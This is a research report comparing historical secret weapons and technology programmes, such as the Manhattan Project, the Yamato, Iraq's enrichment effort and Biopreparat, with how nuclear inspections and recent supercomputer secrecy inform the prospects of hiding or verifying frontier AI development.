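Much of the evidence was easy to see. An Allied committee that read industrial catalogues found a German firm advertising military aircraft, to be built at its Copenhagen branch. The treaty had abolished the German General Staff, but the army ministry's telephone directory had a section headed "Generalstab". A British attaché noticed that the army's dummy anti-tank guns had wooden barrels but real steel carriages, shields and sights. He reckoned that if the army had secretly made the barrels and stored them nearby, it could equip every unit with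 working guns in a few hours.

These officers also judged the scale of rearmament fairly well. In a report on the situation in January 1930, the head of the British army wrote that the German army was not a menace to the peace of Europe. In 1931 the German army had ten tanks in operation and 70 aircraft, and as late as March 1933 it had only enough ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland. In October 1933, after Hitler had come to power, the French general staff estimated that the German army had about 140,000 men. Burns and Urquidi call this estimate quite accurate, although the French probably overestimated the army's artillery.

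Germany was therefore not badly underrated. It gained strategic room because other governments did not stop it, even though they knew what it was doing. In 1933 France compiled a dossier on German violations. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of it, but the Foreign Office refused to help take it to the League of Nations because it feared wrecking disarmament talks. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would introduce conscription. According to a study that Burns and Urquidi cite, by then he had stopped trying to conceal German rearmament and wanted to exaggerate it.

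### A battleship with the wrong guns

Japan began building the *Yamato* in 1937 and a sister ship, the *Musashi*, in 1938. They were the largest battleships ever built. Each displaced about 64,000 tons before fuel and carried nine 46-centimetre (18.1-inch) guns. The shipyards swore their workers to secrecy and put up screens around the hulls.

Foreign observers still knew that Japan was building something very large. According to an essay on the naval reference site NavWeaps, the US naval attaché in Tokyo reported in 1936 that Japan had designs for warships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. His successor reported in January 1938 that Japan was building two battleships with 16-inch guns and "considerably greater tonnage than 35,000 tons", the old treaty limit. A year later a British attaché saw the light of welding torches through the screens at Nagasaki and used it to estimate that the hull was at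 least 720 feet long. Its actual length was about 860 feet.

The guns were much harder to get right, partly because the Japanese navy lied about them in its own paperwork. It officially labelled them 40-centimetre guns. American estimates then moved towards the truth and away from it again:

- In October 1942 the Office of Naval Intelligence in Washington put the ships at 35,000 tons, with nine 16-inch guns.
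- By the spring of 1943 the Pacific Fleet's intelligence staff listed nine guns of 17.7 inches, which was nearly correct.
- In October 1943 American codebreakers read a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition, which helped to persuade the navy that the guns were 16-inch after all.
- In February 1944 two reconnaissance aircraft photographed the Japanese base at Truk, and one of the ships appeared in the corner of a picture. Photo interpreters correctly estimated 18-inch guns. Ship designers agreed that such a ship would displace at least 60,000 tons, then argued that it would be impractical to build.
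- In June 1944 a captured Japanese clerk repeated his navy's jokes about the "special type" guns, which convinced the Pacific Fleet's chief analyst.

Even so, the Washington office's weekly bulletin of 30 August 1944 rejected the larger calibre and put the *Yamato* at 40,000 tons. *The truth about Japan's "mystery ships"*, an American magazine article written after the *Musashi* sank in October 1944, still estimated nearly 45,000 tons and "probably 16-inchers". American staff officers were using the correct calibre by April 1945, when carrier aircraft sank the *Yamato*.

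During the same period the US Navy often knew exactly where the ship was. Schulz's history for the National Security Agency, *Comint and the Torpedoing of the Battleship Yamato*, describes how codebreakers followed the ship's voyage from Japan to Truk in December 1943, and how the submarine *Skate* torpedoed it on Christmas Day. Schulz writes that the Allies already knew the ship's size, but the bulletin of August 1944 suggests that this knowledge had not reached everyone, or that not everyone believed it.

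Japan gained very little from the secret, because the American mistake would have mattered only in a gun battle that never took place. Aircraft carriers had made big guns much less important, and both ships spent most of the war in harbour.

### The bomb that Congress paid for

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942. It employed around 130,000 people at its peak in 1944 and cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. The army built whole towns for it in Tennessee, Washington state and New Mexico. The project needed so much metal for electromagnets that it borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury.

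Keeping the Manhattan Project secret depended on managing people's curiosity. In June 1943 the wartime Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of related materials, and most complied. Managers told workers only what their tasks required, so thousands of people who operated the uranium plants had no idea what they were making. The War Department put the money into broad budget lines and briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the plant in Washington state but agreed to drop the matter at the secretary of war's request. He got a full account in April 1945, after becoming president.

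Some information about the Manhattan Project leaked within the United States. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press printed a story about a forbidden town in New Mexico and named its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer. But Germany and Japan remained largely unaware of how far the Americans had got. German nuclear physicists were being held in an English country house when they heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945, and several at first refused to believe it.

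The Soviet Union, by contrast, knew about the bomb work almost from the start. Its agents in Britain reported on British bomb research in 1941, and two physicists at the New Mexico laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, later independently passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Getting the design from two people reassured Soviet officials that it was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first bomb, tested in 1949. Even a Soviet physicist with no access to the spies' reports had guessed that the Americans were doing secret work, because American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

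The Manhattan Project's leaders worked hard to avoid questions from Congress, which was paying for the bomb but knew much less about it than Stalin did.

### A mathematical secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key that is the only practical way to unlock it. Banks, websites and messaging services now depend on it.

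Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were the first to discover public-key cryptography. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, devised a working method based on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. By his own account, it took him a single evening. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ told its American partner, the National Security Agency, but did not use the discovery at the time, partly because computers were too slow.

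Researchers in the United States then made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key exchange in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a system almost identical to Cocks's. GCHQ let them take the credit for 20 years. Diffie heard a rumour and went to see Ellis in 1982, but learned little. GCHQ released the papers in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

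This secret lasted the longest of the five, and no outsider ever forced its disclosure. But a secret discovery is valuable mainly while rivals lack it, and here that period lasted three years counting from Cocks, or six counting from Ellis. For the next two decades, GCHQ was hiding only that it had made the discovery first.

### The aircraft that flew at night

A stealth aircraft's shape and surface send very little energy back to the radar. The physics behind the F-117 was public. Its designers at Lockheed drew on equations that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in Moscow in 1962. Lockheed was flying secret test aircraft by the end of 1977.

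In August 1980, after press leaks, the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States had developed technology to make aircraft very hard to detect by radar. He gave no details. The F-117 first flew ten months later, and the Air Force eventually received 59. It based them at a remote airfield in Nevada, kept them in hangars during the day, and for years flew them only at night.

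The public suspected that the US had a stealth fighter but was wrong about its design. In 1986 a toy company began selling a model of the "F-19 stealth fighter", which had a smooth, curved body. The real aircraft was called the F-117 and had flat panels and sharp edges. When an F-117 crashed in California that year, the Air Force sealed off the area and refused to identify the aircraft. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988 and released one blurred photograph. It wanted to fly the aircraft in daylight and train with other units, which it could not do while denying that the F-117 existed.

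Soviet intelligence knew that the technology was real, but it may have believed the misleading technical details that Green and Long describe.

### What the cases have in common

| Project | Size | Hidden fact | Who did not know | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | 350 million marks approved in 1928; ten tanks and 70 aircraft in 1931 | Banned weapons, training and funds | German parliament at first; the Allies knew most of it | About five years until the first major exposure in 1926; openly announced in 1935 | Journalists, politicians and attachés, then Hitler |
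| *Yamato* | Two ships of about 64,000 tons each | Gun calibre and tonnage | US naval intelligence | Six to seven years | Photographs and a prisoner |
| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 people at its peak; $2 billion | Existence and purpose | The public, most of Congress, Germany and Japan | Three years | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| Public-key cryptography | A few mathematicians | The discovery itself | The public and outside researchers | 24 to 27 years | GCHQ's own announcement |
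| F-117 | 59 aircraft | Existence, shape and performance | The public, and the Soviet Union in part | Seven years from first flight | The Pentagon's own announcement |

The durations are not strictly comparable. American analysts worked out the truth about the *Yamato*'s guns, but the governments behind the Manhattan Project, the F-117 and the cryptography discovery chose when to end the secrecy. Those three secrets might have lasted longer if the governments had not disclosed them.

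A secret technology's performance has tended to stay hidden longer than its existence. Attachés knew by 1938 that Japan was building enormous battleships, but US government publications still gave the wrong gun size in 1944. Americans had known since 1980 that stealth aircraft were possible, but a toy company's model of one still had the wrong shape. Shortly after Hiroshima, the US government published a long official history of the bomb project that left out how the plutonium bomb worked.

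The exception is GCHQ, which hid the existence of its discovery for longer than any of the others hid anything. The discovery was a piece of mathematics that needed no shipyard or airfield, so outsiders had nothing to notice. Training a frontier AI model takes a large industrial site, as building a battleship does, but a better training method may be an idea that a few people can write down in an evening. On this evidence, outsiders would discover the site first and the method last.

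Small teams also kept their secrets better than large ones, though five cases are too few to separate the effect of size from other factors. The Manhattan Project's secrecy ended after three years because the United States dropped the bomb, so it is fairer to compare what leaked while each project was still secret. Two spies leaked the Manhattan Project's most important design within about a year of each other, while little more than a rumour leaked from GCHQ in 27 years. GCHQ's secret was also much less tempting, since no foreign government was looking for it.

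The clearest pattern is that a programme can stay secret from one observer but not another. The German army hid its Soviet schools from its own parliament for years while British officers were learning the details. The United States hid the Manhattan Project from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. A government that says it has kept a programme secret may have hidden it only from the observers it had in mind, and not from the one that matters.

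A state may not find out for a long time that a rival has discovered its secret, because rivals hide what they know. When the *Skate* came home, the admiral in charge of Pacific submarines credited it with damaging a 20,000-ton cruiser or battleship. Schulz explains that the admiral knew the target was the *Yamato* but did not say so, even in a confidential report. If Japan had learned how much he knew, it might have realised that the Americans were reading its messages. The United States did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949. This makes it hard for a state to judge the risk of hiding its AI progress, since it may think discovery is unlikely when a rival already knows.

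### How well the comparison fits AI

People most often compare a secret AI programme with the Manhattan Project, but that case would be the hardest to repeat because the United States was at war. Newspapers accepted censorship, the army could assign soldiers to the project, and officials could talk a senator out of an investigation by appealing to the war effort. Shortages and strange building sites were normal, so the project's did not stand out. A government that wanted the same powers in peacetime would have to ask for them, which would attract attention.

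Nobody could photograph the American sites from above, because German aircraft could not reach Tennessee and the first spy satellites were 15 years away. Today a private company could photograph a new town of that size within days. The Air Force could hide the F-117 from Soviet satellites by wheeling it into a hangar, but a data centre cannot be moved.

Anthropic, one of several AI companies, has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, more than 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Hiding a programme anywhere near that size would be a larger task than any of the five governments attempted.

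In other ways, AI should be easier to hide than a weapon. The Truk photograph helped because the size of a battleship's guns is visible from the air, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how good its models are. A developer can also use a model internally every day without revealing it, whereas the F-117 had to leave its hangar to be useful. The closest precedent for a hidden advance in AI methods is probably GCHQ's cryptographic discovery, which outsiders repeated within a few years, even though hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography then. Thousands of people now work on AI in competing laboratories, often starting from the same published papers, so someone else would probably find a new method sooner.

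### The secrets that are missing

Any list of famous secrets leaves out those that nobody has discovered. If the agency had not released its papers in 1997, a history of secret technology would not mention the GCHQ case, and the longest duration in the table would be about seven years instead of 27.

An invented example shows how far this can distort an average. Suppose 100 secret projects begin in the same year, and each has a 3% chance of coming to light in any year. After 40 years, about 70 of them are known. A historian who correctly dates those 70 will find that they stayed secret for about 16 years on average. That is about half the true average for all 100, which is about 33 years because the 30 still hidden will stay secret much longer.

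An opposite bias makes secrecy look easier than it is. Books about secrecy rarely include projects that leaked in their first month, because there is no story to tell. Nobody knows how many projects either bias leaves out, so the five cases cannot give the odds that a hidden programme would succeed. They do show how long secrecy has lasted: three years for a wartime effort the size of the Manhattan Project, six or seven years for the performance of a weapon that rivals were actively trying to assess, and decades for an idea.

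The list also depends on who opened their archives. When Germany and Japan lost the Second World War, the Allies captured many of their records and questioned their officers. Britain and the United States chose to release theirs decades later, with gaps. Historians know much less about secret projects in the Soviet Union and China, where the government could control the press and the movement of workers even in peacetime. Those projects might be a better guide to what a determined state could do with AI, but they are the most likely to be missing from the list.

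## How did weapons programmes hide from inspectors?

Most governments have promised by treaty not to build nuclear or biological weapons, and in the nuclear case they let international inspectors check. Several secretly broke their promise. Observers could compare what they saw with a written declaration and could sometimes enter the buildings, so they had more information than the attachés who tried to guess the size of the *Yamato*'s guns. Even so, inspectors were rarely the first to find what a government had hidden.

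### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, and an enrichment plant raises that share to about 90% for most weapons. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant then has to separate it. Making fissile material is usually the longest and most expensive part of building a bomb.

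The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to build any and to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's checks, called safeguards, work much like a stocktake in a warehouse. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

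If a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 517, three are unaccounted for, though measurement error or residue in the pipes may explain the gap. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the error they expect and with the amount needed for a bomb, which the agency puts at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

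These checks can catch a government that takes material from a declared plant, but not one that never declared the material, because they only count what has been declared. Several countries with active weapons programmes also declined to join the early treaty, as did France and China, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

### Iraq's other buildings

Iraq belonged to the NPT and regularly hosted inspectors. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) estimated that the programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion over the decade. Both had served on the inspection teams that uncovered the programme.

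Much of Iraq's early work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that the IAEA visited twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors checked the reactor fuel there while Iraqi engineers tested enrichment equipment in other buildings. The IAEA could demand a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere, and no government had given it evidence that would justify one in Iraq. Its directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

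Intelligence agencies missed the programme too. Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used the method in the Manhattan Project and dropped it as inefficient, so few experts expected anyone to try it again. Davis and Kay write that analysts failed to consider how much modern electronics could improve it. AI analysts could make a similar mistake about a training method that leading laboratories have tried and abandoned.

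By 1990 Iraq was installing production machines at a plant in Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, and building a copy further north. The Tarmiya plant came to light partly by accident. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it.

The ceasefire terms formally gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found wrecked, empty buildings, but noticed that the Tarmiya site had a far larger power supply than it needed to make electrical transformers, which Iraq said was its purpose. The substation could deliver 175 megawatts, more than enough for 100,000 H100 AI chips. That same month, an engineer defected and described Iraq's programme to enrich uranium with magnets, and veterans of the Manhattan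 Project studied photographs of the site.

In late June, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp, and Iraq refused to let them in. From a water tower they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Two inspectors drove after the convoy and photographed the magnets while Iraqi guards shot at them. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. It still denied trying to build a bomb until inspectors found the design records in Baghdad that September.

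Observers had badly underestimated the programme. Hirsch (2004) reports that pre-war estimates gave Iraq at least four or five years before it could make enough material for a bomb. The inspectors estimated 18 to 30 months. That figure is uncertain, because only eight of the 70 planned machines at Tarmiya were running when the war began, and none had reached its intended performance. The shock was still affecting American analysts in 2002, when they made the opposite mistake and concluded that Iraq had restarted a programme that no longer existed.

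### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA spent the next few years rebuilding its safeguards system. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that safeguards had worked well for declared material, but the agency was poorly equipped to find undeclared activity. The agency could adopt some new tools under its existing powers, such as satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the cloth for tiny particles.

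In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The IAEA analysed samples from the plant and found that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. Inspectors were the first to prove this declaration false, and they did so at a declared site.

Other changes needed the consent of each government. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. The state must then report on its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and on related research and trade. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site, which at Tuwaitha would have given them access to the other three-quarters. They can also ask to visit places the state has not declared. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*,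 inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice for such a visit, but can give as little as two hours' notice for some inspections of declared facilities.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025. Syria had not adopted the protocol when it built its reactor, and neither had North Korea. Iran has applied it only for limited periods.

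Even with these rights, inspectors take a long time to establish that a country has no hidden programme. The European Union's *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards* (2026) says the IAEA has reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning it believes all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted the protocol.

Reform came only after inspections failed in Iraq. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, while commercial technology that can help a hidden programme improves continuously. AI oversight has had no crisis comparable to Iraq.

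### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main sponsors, yet it founded Biopreparat in 1973, the year after signing. Biopreparat looked like a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, and did produce some, but its main job was to develop weapons from diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked for it.

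Western governments had one major clue to the wider Soviet effort. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. In the 1990s outside researchers could finally interview the victims' families, and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

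Biopreparat had existed for 16 years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave the first detailed account of it. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and revealed much more. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme that year.

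Iraq hid its weapons programme for about nine years while under inspection, compared with 16 years for Biopreparat, which was not inspected. Iraq's programme came to light because the country lost a war, so inspections don't explain the difference. Without the war, it might have stayed hidden until Iraq had a bomb.

### Syria, Iran and North Korea

Syria was also an NPT member when it began building a reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001. *Seeking the Bomb* (Narang, 2022) describes how American and Israeli analysts had seen the building in satellite images for years without much concern. It had no visible defences and little traffic, and looked like one of many abandoned structures in the area. In March 2007 Israeli agents copied the files on a laptop belonging to the head of Syria's atomic agency, and learned that the building contained a copy of a North Korean reactor.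 Israel bombed it that September, probably weeks before Syria would have loaded the fuel.

IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008. Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building, but samples the inspectors took still contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

Iran began working on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that now do most of the world's uranium enrichment, in 1985. It started building a large centrifuge plant at Natanz in about 2000. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the site, possibly with information from a foreign intelligence service. By then the programme had stayed out of public view for about 17 years, including about two years of work on the plant.

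The unfinished plant did not in itself break the rules then in force, which required Iran to report a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had also tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium. In 2003 inspectors took samples at a workshop in Tehran where some of these tests had happened. They found particles of enriched uranium even though Iran had renovated the rooms first.

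By about 2006, Iran was building its next secret plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence services found it and watched it for some time without saying so. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently because it had realised they knew. The three governments announced the discovery four days later.

More recently, the IAEA has known that a plant exists but been unable to find it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the visit never happened. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells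 UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since the attack. Iran refuses to discuss their return while it is under military threat. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage should consider that attacking a programme outsiders can partly see may leave them seeing less of it.

North Korea revealed its own centrifuge plant in November 2010, when it invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, to its Yongbyon nuclear centre. Hecker expected at most a few small groups of centrifuges, but officials took the visitors to a window above a modern hall and told them it held 2,000. They said construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the last international inspectors. The hall was inside an old fuel factory that inspectors had known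 well, on one of the most closely watched sites in the world.

American officials had accused North Korea of a secret enrichment effort as early as 2002, but they had underestimated its progress. Hecker thought North Korea could not have built the hall so quickly without practising elsewhere first, which implied at least one more site that outsiders had not found.

### Hiding as a strategy

Narang, a political scientist at MIT, sorts governments that have wanted nuclear weapons by how they pursued them. "Sprinters", such as the Soviet Union and China, built a bomb as fast as they could because nobody was likely to stop them. "Sheltered pursuers", such as Israel and North Korea, relied on the tolerance of a stronger country. "Hedgers", such as Japan, acquired much of the technology but stopped short of building a weapon. "Hiders" had powerful enemies and no protector, so they put secrecy ahead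 of speed and hoped to finish a bomb before they were discovered.

He counts ten states that tried to hide their programmes: Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. Only South Africa got a bomb while still hiding. No sprinter or sheltered pursuer has failed.

Narang attributes the poor record to secrecy slowing programmes down. A state hiding a programme avoids the most efficient methods because they are easier to notice, so the work takes longer and outsiders have more time to discover it. If outsiders had a 15% chance of finding a programme each year, one that took five years would have a 44% chance of finishing undiscovered, and one that took ten would have a 20% chance.

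The count of one in ten treats a state as having failed if it did not get a bomb while hiding, which is not always the same as getting caught. Pakistan, for example, hid from 1972 to 1979, then gained American protection and succeeded. In a review of Narang's *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer (2024) finds his theory of how states choose a strategy less rigorous than it looks, partly because it considers whether a formal alliance exists but not whether anyone believes in it. That criticism affects the theory more than the count. The count also cannot include any state that kept its bomb secret for good.

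South Africa's government announced in 1970 that it could enrich uranium, so foreigners knew about the work but not how far it had gone. From 1975 the United States and others pressed it to join the NPT and open all its facilities, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of that pressure. It refused. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and South Africa called off the test after foreign protests. It went on to build six bombs, and Narang estimates that it had the first by 1979.

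South Africa decided to give up its bombs in 1989, as apartheid was nearing its end, and joined the NPT in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal them publicly until March 1993. The United States had suspected a weapons programme but had little firm information. In MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* (2022), Narang attributes this partly to geography, because American intelligence had a poor view of the southern hemisphere. South Africa, the only country in Narang's list to hide its programme successfully, also built its bombs before it joined the treaty, when inspectors had no right to enter its enrichment plant.

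The punishment for getting caught varied widely. Narang notes that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, lost his reactor but kept power (rebels overthrew him years later for other reasons). A government may accept a high chance of discovery if it expects to lose only the programme.

### How long each one lasted

The detection lag is the time between the start of a hidden activity and its discovery by outsiders. Some start dates are approximate.

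| Programme | Start | Discovery | Detection lag | How outsiders found out | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment work | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | War, a defector, then inspectors | Declared material |
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A defector | Nothing |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Files that Israeli agents copied | Declared material |
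| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 years (17 for the whole programme) | An exile group, possibly with foreign help | Declared material |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 at the latest | 3 years or less | Western intelligence | Declared material |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall | 2009 | 2010 | 19 months | North Korea's own invitation | Nothing after April 2009 |
| South Africa's bombs | 1974 | Suspected 1977, confirmed 1993 | 3 or 19 years | A Soviet satellite, then the government | Nothing at the enrichment plant until 1991 |

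People or documents from inside the programme were decisive in Iraq, the Soviet Union and Syria. Satellites had photographed Syria's al-Kibar site for years, but only files from a laptop showed that it was a nuclear reactor. Inspectors contributed most after somebody had told them where to look. They could then measure, photograph and take samples, which could turn a suspicion into proof that other governments would accept.

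The table can't show how many governments never tried to hide a programme because they expected inspectors to catch them. This deterrence may be the main benefit of inspection, but nobody can measure it directly.

### Uranium and chips

AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the cloth wipes that nuclear inspectors use to collect uranium particles. Those particles survive renovation and even bombing, and a laboratory can use them to work out how far the uranium was enriched. A data centre gives off heat and draws power while it runs, but it leaves no residue that shows afterwards whether its chips trained a frontier model or forecast the weather. Inspectors would have to rely on records and on the machines themselves, as most proposals for AI inspections assume.

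A hidden AI programme is also harder to recognise than a nuclear one once someone has found it. An undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious in itself because the material has few civilian uses, whereas AI chips have thousands. AI is closer to biology, where the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and where the visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 left with strong suspicions but no admission. A company could also repeat Iraq's approach at Tuwaitha by registering a data centre, opening it to inspectors and still using part of it for unreported work.

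Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, which gives observers a large advantage. Uranium ore is common, and Iraq extracted some of its uranium from phosphate used for fertiliser. By contrast, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips designed outside China, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A chip register could start with figures from the manufacturer, which may have no stake in keeping the buyer's secret, whereas the IAEA has to start with what a government chooses to declare. The main gap would be China's own chip factories, which foreign inspectors have no right to visit.

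Such a register would have to be fairly accurate. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, an error of 1% would leave 160,000 of them unaccounted for. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in under three weeks. However, AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for decades. A hidden programme would therefore have to keep buying chips, and each purchase would risk detection.

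Allison and Herzog point out that the last step of a nuclear programme, assembling the weapon, is hard to observe because it can happen in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the large plants that produce the material. The same approach would make sense for AI, where training is easier to see than internal use. However, a state can stop hiding once it has a working bomb, because others can rarely take the bomb away. An AI developer's lead lasts only until rivals catch up, so it may have to keep its best model secret for as long as it wants the advantage.

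## Has advanced computing work been hidden in recent years?

Since 2021, several advanced computing projects in China and the United States have surprised outsiders. Some organisations kept their work secret, some didn't announce it, and others published it but few people in government paid attention. Foreign inspectors had no access to the projects, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, academics and a company that takes electronics apart.

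### Supercomputers missing from the list

The TOP500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November. To enter, an operator runs a standard calculation called Linpack and submits the result. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017, but China later stopped entering its best ones.

In October 2021 the trade publication The Next Platform reported that two Chinese supercomputers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, had each passed one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second. No computer on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers had done that. The operators of the two Chinese machines had run Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the list, in March but had not submitted the results.

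The machines themselves were not really secret, but China was withholding an official measurement of their speed. Chinese teams submitted papers about their work on the machines for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award. Data Center Dynamics reported that David Kahaner, who founded a group that follows Asian technology, described both machines at a public conference that November. Early reports gave both a sustained speed of about 1.05 exaflops, while Kahaner put Tianhe-3 at 1.3, according to the same outlet. In South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500 ranking, said their performance "remains a mystery".

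The news took seven months to get out. The Next Platform first heard about the results in April 2021 from someone at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the engineers would get no international recognition, but it did not confirm the story until October. Anyone who relied on the ranking alone stayed misinformed for longer. In 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first exascale computer on the list. China still had 173 entries, more than any other country, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, but neither of the new machines was among them.

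Fear of American sanctions is the most likely reason for the silence. Washington restricted exports to five Chinese supercomputer makers in 2019, as MIT Technology Review reported, and blacklisted seven more organisations in April 2021. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade friction. The state newspaper Global Times openly gave the same reason in its 2024 editorial *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'*, writing that companies that do well in the ranking risk harsher sanctions. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.

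Some specialists who spoke to The Next Platform suspected instead that China did not want to take first place only to lose it to Frontier a few months later. One suggested that China wanted to make the ranking less valuable by leaving it. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) mentions industry concern about whether the machines used chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese supplier that Washington could pressure.

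If sanctions were the reason, China was hiding strength to keep a rival from reacting, in line with Green and Long's theory. The secrecy doesn't seem to have worked very well. The United States imposed sanctions in April 2021, a month after the Linpack runs and before any press report, and blacklisted another 13 Chinese organisations in October 2023. It might have gone further if China had claimed first place, but there is no way to check.

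The silence left American officials less certain. Woo (2024) wrote in *The US-China Supercomputer Rivalry* that it had become harder for the US government to tell which country had the faster machines. Some academics searched research papers for clues and questioned Chinese colleagues at conferences.

In June 2026 China returned to the top of the list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, had reached 2.198 exaflops, about a fifth more than the previous leader, El Capitan in California. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) quotes the industry analyst Addison Snell, who was surprised that China had submitted the machine, though not by its speed. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the list. When the next list came out in November, TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system.

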